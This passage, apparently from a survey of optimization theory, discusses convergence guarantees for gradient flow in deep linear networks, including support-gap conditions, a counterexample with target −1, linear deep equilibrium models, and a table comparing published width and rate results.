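Zhang and Peyré's guarantee for heavy-ball momentum requires an additional condition on the initial energy and the damping. Sufficiently large starting weights satisfy this condition, but they also bring the guarantee closer to the lazy regime.

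#### Why the width follows the rank of the covariance

If the hidden units start as m independent random draws, Σ(0) is a sample covariance. Suppose that the distribution they come from has a covariance $\tilde\Sigma$ of rank s and a support gap $\tilde g$. All draws lie in an s-dimensional space, so a standard concentration bound for well-behaved distributions such as the Gaussian gives

$$(1-\tau)\tilde\Sigma\;\preceq\;\Sigma(0)\;\preceq\;(1+\tau)\tilde\Sigma$$

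with probability at least 1 − δ, once m is at least a constant times (s + log(2/δ))/τ². (Here A ⪯ B means that B − A is positive semidefinite.) The lower bound alone guarantees a gap of at least $(1-\tau)\tilde g$. The training examples play no part in this argument, so their number doesn't appear in the width.

This explains the two widths given earlier. Drawing both layers at random gives rank d + k, while starting the layer on the higher-dimensional side at zero gives rank min(d, k), the lowest that allows a positive gap. This method of proof does need more width when both layers are random. With one output and isotropic Gaussian starting weights, the gap is zero with high probability if m is at most d/16, so the theorem gives no guarantee, though gradient flow may still converge.

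### Why depth needs an extra assumption

For deep networks, Zhang and Peyré's theorem assumes that the norm of every residual $R_l$ stays below some B < L. Layer l maps x to $(I+R_l/L)x$, where $R_l$ is the lower left block of that layer's covariance. Each layer keeps its support gap, because its covariance obeys the two-layer equation with the products of the other layers on either side of E. They still have to assume the bound because the gap doesn't prevent $R_l/L$ from cancelling the identity.

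The target −1 again shows that the assumption can fail. Let the input and output be single numbers, and give every layer the starting covariance $I_2$, so that every gap is 2. The layers stay identical, each with a residual ρ and the covariance

$$\begin{pmatrix}\sqrt{1+\rho^2}&\rho\\\rho&\sqrt{1+\rho^2}\end{pmatrix},$$

whose determinant is always 1. With two or more layers, ρ falls from 0 towards −L, so the output tends to zero and the loss stops at 1/2, as in the earlier failures with this target. In the limit of infinite depth, the target is out of reach altogether, because the network then computes the solution of a linear differential equation, which always has a positive determinant.

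### Networks defined by an equilibrium

One infinitely deep linear model avoids this problem. A deep equilibrium model applies the same layer repeatedly until the output stops changing. *Gradient descent dynamics for deep equilibrium models* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2026) studies the linear version, whose output y solves y = Ux + Vy, where U and V are trained matrices. With M = I − V, the network computes the map $\Theta=M^{-1}U$.

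Multiplying M and U on the left by the same invertible matrix leaves Θ unchanged. In an ordinary product, by contrast, one layer would need the matrix and its neighbour the inverse. As a result, gradient flow here conserves a sum instead of a difference:

$$C=MM^\top+UU^\top=M\,(I+\Theta\Theta^\top)\,M^\top .$$

If M starts invertible, C is positive definite, and the second form of C gives

$$\sigma_{\min}(M)^2\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda_{\min}(C)}{1+\|\Theta\|^2}.$$

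When $XX^\top$ is invertible, the decreasing loss keeps Θ bounded, so M stays away from singularity. Dandapanthula and Ramdas extend the result to redundant features and arbitrary labels. They prove a linear rate from every start with invertible M, for gradient flow and for gradient descent with small enough steps. Convergence also holds when the target is −1. With one input and one output, (M, U) moves along a circle, and Θ changes sign where U passes through zero. |M| is largest there, and the gradient doesn't vanish.

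### The guarantees side by side

The table omits constants and all logarithms except log(1/ε). Outside the lazy regime, none of these theorems gives an explicit rate for ordinary Gaussian starting weights in networks with more than two layers.

| Result | Architecture | Start | Condition on the data | Sufficient width | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and Hu | L layers | Gaussian | none | L r κ³ k | κ log(1/ε) steps |
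| Hu and colleagues | L layers | orthogonal | none | r̃ κ² k, at least d | κ log(1/ε) steps |
| Zou and colleagues | L residual layers, fixed Gaussian outer layers | identity | none | r κ² k, at least d + k | κ log(1/ε) steps |
| Wu and colleagues | L layers, all trained | identity, output layer zero | whitened | d | L³ log(1/ε) steps |
| Arora and colleagues | L layers | nearly balanced, loss below any rank-deficient solution | whitened, Φ of full rank | min(d, k) | L³ (‖Φ‖_F/c)^(6−4/L) log(1/ε) steps |
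| Chitour and colleagues | two layers | almost every | full row rank, distinct singular values | k | none |
| Bah and colleagues | two layers | almost every | XXᵀ invertible | any | none |
| Nguegnang, Rauhut and Terstiege | two layers, finite steps | almost every in a bounded set | XXᵀ invertible | any | none |
| Xu and colleagues (2025) | two layers | almost every | XXᵀ invertible | d + k | linear, no lower bound on the constant |
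| Zhang and Peyré | two layers | positive support gap g | none | rank of the starting covariance | gap shrinks like exp(−2gσ_r(X)²t) |
| Dandapanthula and Ramdas | linear equilibrium model | every start with M invertible | none | no hidden width | linear, constant depends on the start |
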